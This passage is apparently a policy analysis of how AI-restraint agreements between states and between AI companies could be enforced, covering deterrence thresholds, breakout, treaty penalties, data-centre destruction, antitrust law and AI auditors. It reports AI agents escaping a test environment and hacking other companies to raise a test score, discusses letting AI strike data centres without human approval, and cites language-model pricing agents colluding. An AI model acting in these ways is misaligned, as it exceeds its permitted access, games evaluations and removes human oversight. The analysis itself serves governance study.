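A does at least as well by keeping the agreement if 4 ≥ 5 − 3dᵏ, that is, if dᵏ is at least 1/3. Compared with keeping the agreement, cheating gives A 1 more in each month before discovery and 2 less in each month after. The threshold of 1/3 is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

B may need to race only for a limited time. The last column of the table shows how long the race must last to deter a government whose d is 0.9, assuming both sides then return to restraint.

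| Months before B responds | Lowest d at which A complies | Length of race needed if d is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 month |
| 4 | 0.76 | 3 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 26 months |
| 12 | 0.91 | No race is long enough |

Fast, honest inspection therefore keeps less patient governments in the agreement and lets the rivals use milder penalties. Milder penalties limit the damage from false alarms. An agreement could survive a month of racing triggered by mistake, but not a permanent race.

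But the delay that matters lasts until B responds, and inspection is only the first part of it. If an AI inspector finds the violation the same day, but B's government argues about the evidence for three months and takes another month to act, the delay is still four months. In North Korea's case, 13 years passed between the inspectors' finding and broad sanctions.

In this model a restorative response is enough, which seems to contradict Iklé. The cheat he describes ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement. But a government that values the agreement ends up worse off than if it had kept its word, because it gets 2 a month instead of 4. Iklé's pessimism applies best to a government that never valued the agreement and signed it only to get a head start.

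B's threat is believable as long as A keeps racing, since B would get 0 by holding back alone. The threat is less believable if A apologises and offers to stop, because both sides would then do better by returning to restraint at once than by racing for another three months. If A expects B to accept the offer, A has little reason to fear being caught. B may have to go through a short, wasteful race to show that it doesn't always forgive.

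### When cheating brings a lasting advantage

The threat of retaliation deters A only if B can still retaliate once it discovers the cheating. Suppose six months of secret work would give A an advantage that B could never undo, and A would get 5 a month from then on. If B needs eight months to find out and respond, A is comparing 5 a month forever from cheating with 4 a month forever from complying. A will cheat however patient it is, a problem arms-control specialists call breakout.

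Usually A can't be sure of succeeding. Let b be the chance that A breaks out before B responds, and suppose A is so patient that the first few months hardly affect its decision. Cheating is then worth about 5b + 2(1 − b) a month, so A cheats if b is more than two thirds. If A expects lasting dominance to bring it 10 a month instead of 5, it cheats if b is more than one quarter. Deterring a government that expects more from dominance therefore requires a higher chance that its rival will respond in time.

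Rivals can shorten the response time or lengthen the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did some of both. Inspectors watched Iran's nuclear sites, and limits on enrichment were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. In an AI agreement, an honest inspector could shorten the response time, but rivals would probably need limits on chips or on the speed of research to lengthen the breakout time.

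### Why a good record of compliance can mislead

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that this emphasis on punishment was mostly misplaced. They thought states generally try to keep their treaties, and that when a state fails, it is usually because the wording is vague, it lacks the money or staff to comply, or change takes longer than expected. In such cases, they thought clarifying the rule and helping the state was more useful than threatening it.

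In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was generally good but rejected this explanation. States often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A government doesn't need to fear punishment to keep such a treaty, so its compliance is no evidence that it would keep a more demanding one. Downs and colleagues expect "deep" treaties, which require large changes in behaviour, to need stronger enforcement.

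The United States and China may not want to let AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons. If so, they could keep their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons for decades without showing much about whether they would keep officers on warships that could fight better without them. But some violations of a naval agreement would be innocent. If the rule is only that a person must be "involved", two honest navies may interpret it differently, and Chayes and Chayes offer better advice for that problem. The navies could use an AI system they both trusted to check in advance whether a planned practice would break the rule.

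The same disagreement affects how to read the historical record. Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms-control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 by how the parties check compliance. In the strictest group, inspectors have a right of access. In the next, states report on themselves, and in the third they can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight. They consider the lack of oversight a political choice that leaves agreements fragile. But some of these agreements may have no oversight because nobody is tempted to break them, so the figure doesn't show that 40 per cent of arms control fails.

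Oversight also does nothing to keep an agreement in force. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, was in the strictest group. It expired in February 2026 with no successor, and Tefera and colleagues say this left the two largest arsenals without formal monitoring for the first time in decades. A known end date also weakens the threat of retaliation. If both sides are sure that an agreement will end in December and that they will race afterwards, neither loses anything later by cheating in December. Each can then expect cheating in December whatever it does in November, so it has no reason to comply in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Real governments are rarely so sure about what will follow, but the reasoning suggests that rivals should renew an agreement well before it runs out.

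A long future also makes agreements harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states that care about the future are easier to deter from cheating, but also have more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose one version of a deal gives A 4.5 a month and B 3.5, and another reverses these numbers. Until they agree on a version, both sides race and get 2 a month. A side that gives in now gets 3.5 a month from the start. A side that holds out for n months before its rival gives in gets 2 a month until then and 4.5 afterwards, which is better if dⁿ is more than 0.6. Holding out is therefore worthwhile for only one month if d is 0.7, but for up to four months if d is 0.9 and up to 50 if d is 0.99. Two very patient governments could race for years before agreeing on terms that they would have no trouble keeping.

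### Penalties that rivals could write into an AI agreement

The United States and China could threaten to cut off a violator's supply of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the two countries or in places under their influence. Together they could probably cut off a third country. The threat is weaker between the two of them, because China has its own chipmakers and the United States doesn't depend on Chinese chips. It would also take effect slowly, since chips the violator had already installed would keep working. A penalty deters only if a government can avoid it by complying. Washington already restricts chip sales to China, so it might get further by offering to relax the restrictions if China complies.

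Losing access to foreign markets would hurt companies that earn a lot abroad. But American chatbots are already mostly unavailable in China, so Beijing has little market access left to take from their makers. A wider suspension of trade would hurt more, but it would also hurt businesses in the country that imposed it, and those businesses would lobby to end it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has designed much harsher penalties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs. The coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could go on to disrupt a project that continued anyway. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If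 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and sets out a procedure:

1. A government that suspects another notifies it. The accused has to acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, a majority of a 15-member council can order an inspection, and the accused has to let the inspectors in within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".
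4. Protective actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members have to try measures such as sanctions first.

The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats on this council but no veto, so no single member could block a finding to protect an ally, as Russia did for Syria. The first two steps could take more than a week. That may be fast enough under this treaty, because it would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would leave a cheater little unmonitored computing power to break out with.

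The last step, the use of force, is the least credible. Under the draft, members must not treat a measured strike as aggression, but a nuclear-armed government whose data centre had just been bombed might ignore that clause. A country may also withdraw with 12 months' notice if it first gives up its large chip clusters. A country that withdraws to build the banned AI will want to keep those clusters, so enforcing this rule depends on the same threat of force.

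Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting secret violations doesn't prevent open ones. Their measures against the spread of the technology focus on countries outside the agreement, which the two leading powers could pressure together. If one of those powers broke the agreement openly, only the other would be strong enough to stop it. Scher and colleagues also say that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI would make it less effective.

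### Threatening to destroy each other's data centres

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues designed a penalty for that case. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes "Plan A", which they recommend but do not predict. Under the plan, the United States and China slow their AI research and let everyone see it, but keep building data centres. Superintelligent AI then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

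The new data centres would make a breakdown more dangerous the longer the agreement lasted, because breakout would become much faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect from the plan's own estimates. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as when the pause began, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. Each tenfold increase would make a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about five times faster, so a cycle that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

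In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo explained how each side could destroy the other's new data centres without starting a world war. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. Each country could also build its new data centres near its rival, so that the rival could seize them with little loss of life if someone found a way around the codes. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

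Forethought points out that the incentives differ from those of nuclear deterrence, which the name recalls. A country deciding whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack has already lost its cities, whereas a country that catches its rival breaking Plan A still has its data centres and would lose them if it punished the rival, because the rival would respond in kind. By the 2030s, preventing rapid rebuilding might also require destroying factories and robots, so the punishment could wipe out most of the physical economy. China would also fall further behind. Forethought calculates that destroying the new data centres would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth, because the United States had far more before the agreement began.

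Kokotajlo wants the penalty to badly harm the country that imposes it, so that nobody uses it in a quarrel about tariffs. But that harm can also deter a country from punishing dangerous violations. Suppose that China would lose a fifth of everything it values if it lost its data centres, and that destroying America's would remove the danger from an American violation. China should impose the penalty only if it thinks the violation has more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining it completely. If its economy comes to depend on AI so much that it would lose three fifths, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. The United States could then run a 50 per cent risk of ruining China without giving China enough reason to respond.

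Kokotajlo accepts part of this objection. He describes a future president who relies on real progress in AI safety to restart the race, while other governments, unsure how dangerous this is, decide not to destroy the data centres. He still considers this outcome better than today's race, because researchers would have had several more years to make AI safe.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that radar can show that a nuclear missile is on its way, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be a warning from experts who disagree with one another. An honest forecaster that both countries trusted could address this weakness by telling them whether a project's risk was above the threshold. But it could also make matters worse by assuring a reckless government that its project was just below the threshold.

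The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything. In one of its scenarios, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents threaten each other until China backs down. A country that depended less on AI might start the destruction on purpose, because its rival would lose more. One of the plan's authors replied that even an agreement with so few rules would improve on the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better procedure.

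Much of the inspection technology is also missing. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. Under the plan, monitoring would go from early prototypes to covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power in roughly three years.

### Letting AI enforce the agreement

To make the threat believable, Forethought suggests that as breakout gets faster, the two countries could let highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. A government could then no longer gamble that its rival would hesitate, and the rival could not overlook a violation to protect its own economy. If both governments were sure that the systems would act, that might deter them from ever violating the agreement.

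This would solve the commitment problem by giving AI the power the agreement was supposed to leave with people. An officer would still review every target at sea, but nobody could refuse or reverse a decision to attack another country's data centres and wreck its economy. The systems would also have to decide what counts as a violation. In the dispute over AI that keeps learning, they would have to choose between the American and Chinese readings of the agreement, a choice the two presidents made themselves in the scenario.

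Mistaken enforcement would be disastrous. Suppose that an enforcement system checks a country once a day, wrongly finds a violation once in 10,000 checks, and attacks whenever it finds one. Over ten years, there is a 31 per cent chance that it attacks a country that has kept its word. Honesty wouldn't prevent this, because an honest system can still be wrong. In September 1983, a computer warned the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov that American missiles were on their way, and he correctly judged that the warning was false. If an enforcement system could attack without human approval, nobody would be in a position to catch such an error.

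The rivals could let people stop the system only if both governments agree. Neither government could then block its own punishment, but together they could call off a mistaken attack. They would need time to talk, though, and that would also give a real violator time to complete the violation. The violator could also use the delay to threaten the other government into calling off the attack. Giving people more power to stop the punishment gives a violator more reason to hope they will use it.

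AI enforcement is easier to defend when the penalty is small and reversible. The system could stop a suspect's chips for two days by withholding the code they need, while people examined the evidence and decided whether to impose a heavier penalty. With the same error rate, there would be a 31 per cent chance of at least one mistaken stoppage in ten years, which both economies could survive. A two-day stoppage would deter a government that expected only a modest gain from cheating, but it would not stop one that had secretly disabled the mechanism and needed only those two days to break out.

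## Agreements between companies

Companies under one government avoid much of what makes restraint between states hard to enforce. They can usually go to court over cheating, whereas two navies have to punish each other's cheating themselves. If a chipmaker breaks a contract with an AI developer, for example, a judge can order it to pay damages. A government can also impose one rule on all companies in its territory, including those that would never have agreed to it, and send inspectors to check that they comply.

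The same government may forbid them to agree at all. Suppose that developers A and B sign the four-month pause their mediator proposed. If A breaks it, an American court may refuse to enforce it, and customers may sue both companies for signing it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But they ordinarily treat an agreement to limit output as illegal per se, meaning they don't consider its justification. A joint pause could fall into this category because it is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

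### From the July letter to the November plan

Felstead was responding to Anthropic, which had said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Sceptics noted that the company had just filed to go public. One of them told Scientific American that "Elon Musk would never slow down".

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

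A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the signatories were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

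In a statement in early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed system of pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei published his own call on 12 September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised its three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the call the day it appeared. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, also names Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

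Amodei had seen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal deal that would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

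The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed on something. Several executives praised an essay on the same day, but that is thin evidence of an agreement, and their statements set no date, limit or penalty. A pause that could work would be much easier to challenge in court because, as Felstead points out, commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating would all help to prove that an agreement existed.

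Washington was unreceptive to an antitrust exemption. Some senators had tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

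The White House preferred the accord it signed with six companies on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

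In November Amodei proposed legislation instead of an agreement. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers unworkable and undesirable.

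The waiting period would matter more as AI research got faster. If a company takes 180 days to build each generation, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 270 days and cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the work to 30 days, the same wait cuts the pace by three quarters. These are upper limits, because people and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

### Is this regulatory capture?

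The plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Critics on the left had similar suspicions about the September proposals. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Hanley and Rao called the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

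A post written on Anthropic's behalf and archived by the newsletter The Code answers that the company's preferred form of pacing would slow only the best models, not those of companies that are catching up. This would be a poor way to protect a leader, because if company A has to wait 90 days and company B is 90 days behind, B may catch up.

But the answer depends on details that a lobbyist could change. A rule for every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually apply to the followers too, and resident evaluators would be harder for a small company to afford than for Anthropic. The critics' suspicion is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing those details, but it isn't evidence that a waiting period would fail to make AI safer.

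### What competitors may agree on

Labs were worried about antitrust law well before the lawsuit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within labs that working together would attract attention from regulators in the United States and abroad, and notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance.

The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop. A signed agreement to stop risks being illegal per se. As a middle option, each company could contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to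 defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the customers' loss. Suppose a pause is worth $1 billion to a company, and its lawyers see a 20 per cent chance of a defeat costing $6 billion. The expected loss of $1.2 billion exceeds the value of the pause, so the company won't sign, even though it would probably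 win in court.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November whether an agreement to slow down for safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several suggested using existing procedures, which let companies ask the Justice Department or the FTC for its view of a plan in advance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said developers had already shown that they don't act to protect society, and wanted regulation instead. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the experts or say how many there were, so "most" may mean only a few people.

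Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. That seems right for sharing test methods or reporting accidents, but it is much less clear for promising to delay a product. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds. Companies obeying it wouldn't be conspiring with their competitors, but he considers it the solution least likely to be adopted soon.

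A company can also act first and hope that others copy it, which requires no agreement. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says rivals have adopted Anthropic's practices after losing recruits over them. Anthropic has already admitted evaluators on its own. But a practice that wins recruits can spread this way more easily than one that makes the company lose its lead, such as waiting 90 days while competitors carry on.

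### Checking a waiting period without passing on trade secrets

If Congress adopted a 90-day waiting period, a regulator would need to know whether developer A's newest model had written code, chosen data or run experiments for its successor during that time. The answer is in A's computing logs, which also contain nearly everything a competitor would want to steal.

An AI auditor in a sealed machine could read the logs and answer the regulator only with "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the law also requires an engineer to approve every change the model proposes to the training program, the auditor could check the engineer's reviews much as an inspector would check a naval officer's.

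As with the naval audits, the timing of a report could reveal a secret. If competitors heard that A had started a waiting period on 3 March, they would know that A had just finished a much stronger model. The auditor should therefore report only to the regulator, which could publish the same statement about every company on fixed dates, whether or not any of them had been waiting.

A court would help with problems that the two navies could not solve. It could order A to open the auditor's encrypted record, question A's engineers under oath and protect those who report violations. The auditor would still need three things that honesty doesn't supply:

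- **A law that defines the violation.** "Much stronger" needs a test, and "help build" has to cover a model that only suggests ideas to an engineer.
- **Access to all of A's work.** A could run the forbidden experiments on rented computers and leave them out of the logs, so cloud companies would have to report large customers.
- **A penalty larger than the gain.** If starting 30 days early is worth $2 billion and the auditor catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $4 billion.

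Existing fines are far below that. California's AI safety law, SB 53, caps them at $1 million per violation. A regulator could instead bar A from releasing the new model until it had waited twice as long as the law requires. This would take away the advantage that A cheated to get, so nobody would have to estimate its value in dollars.

### The same intermediary could run a cartel

Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high face the same difficulties as rivals who agree on restraint. Each gains by offering a hidden discount, the others may not notice for months, and no court will enforce the deal. An honest AI auditor that read every invoice and reported only "complied" or "cheated" would solve the problem of detecting hidden discounts.

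The auditor would make the cartel more stable by shortening the time in which a member can profit from cheating, just as fast inspection makes a restraint agreement more stable. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools would help price-fixers and that AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society.

This problem has already arisen in the American housing market. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using confidential data from competing landlords. RealPage denied wrongdoing and agreed to a settlement in November 2025. It would stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, use such data to train its models only if it was at least a year old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The case closely resembles the misuse of an auditor, because each landlord could benefit from its competitors'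 secrets without reading them.

Pricing systems may not need an intermediary to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market and learned, without communicating, to charge more than competitors normally would. When one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices on their own, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high. Both experiments used simulated markets, so they show that such collusion is possible but don't measure how common it is.

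American guidance on cooperation between competitors dates from 2000. The Justice Department and the FTC are now revising it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) lists algorithmic pricing among the developments they must address.

A slowdown can itself serve as a cartel. Training a new model costs a great deal, and if every company delays its next one, all of them save money while subscribers keep paying for the old ones. An auditor could truthfully confirm that everyone had kept a pause that made nobody safer. Legislators could choose among several safeguards:

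| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the terms | Secret clauses about prices or customers | Terms that harm customers openly, and unwritten side deals |
| Make a regulator a party | Companies judging their own compliance | A regulator that favours the companies or follows political orders |
| Limit what companies may agree on | Using a safety deal to fix prices, wages or market shares | Delays longer than safety requires |

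Publishing the terms is the easiest of these and should be a condition of the others, but a public agreement to limit output can still be illegal. An official's approval doesn't make it legal either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices. The regulator would need authority from Congress, and the companies would need to stay within it.

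The auditor's program could enforce the limits by accepting questions about waiting periods and human review and refusing any about prices, customers or planned release dates. The rule should also state which test result ends a delay, so that companies can't prolong it for profit. A statute that set the waiting period and had the auditor report only to the regulator would offer the best protection, because the companies would have no reason to negotiate with each other.

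### Companies outside the agreement

A private agreement binds only the companies that sign it. If four leading developers wait 90 days and a fifth refuses, the fifth gains 90 days on the others. A statute would bind the fifth as well, and it could apply to everything American companies train, so that none of them could avoid the wait by renting a data centre abroad.

Foreign developers are harder to reach. The United States could bar them from selling models that hadn't gone through a waiting period, but that wouldn't stop them from building such models and using them at home. If American companies were six months ahead of their Chinese rivals and lost three months to each waiting period, their lead would be gone after two generations of models, assuming the rivals kept their pace.

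The loss would be smaller if the rivals depended on American technology. Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips, and Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A rival that uses distillation would have less to copy while the leaders waited. But forcing foreign developers to slow down could make their governments less willing to accept a waiting period of their own.

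An American waiver wouldn't bind foreign regulators. The European Commission could still treat a pause as a cartel if it affected European customers. Even within the United States, Felstead notes, state attorneys general don't have to follow a federal decision not to prosecute.
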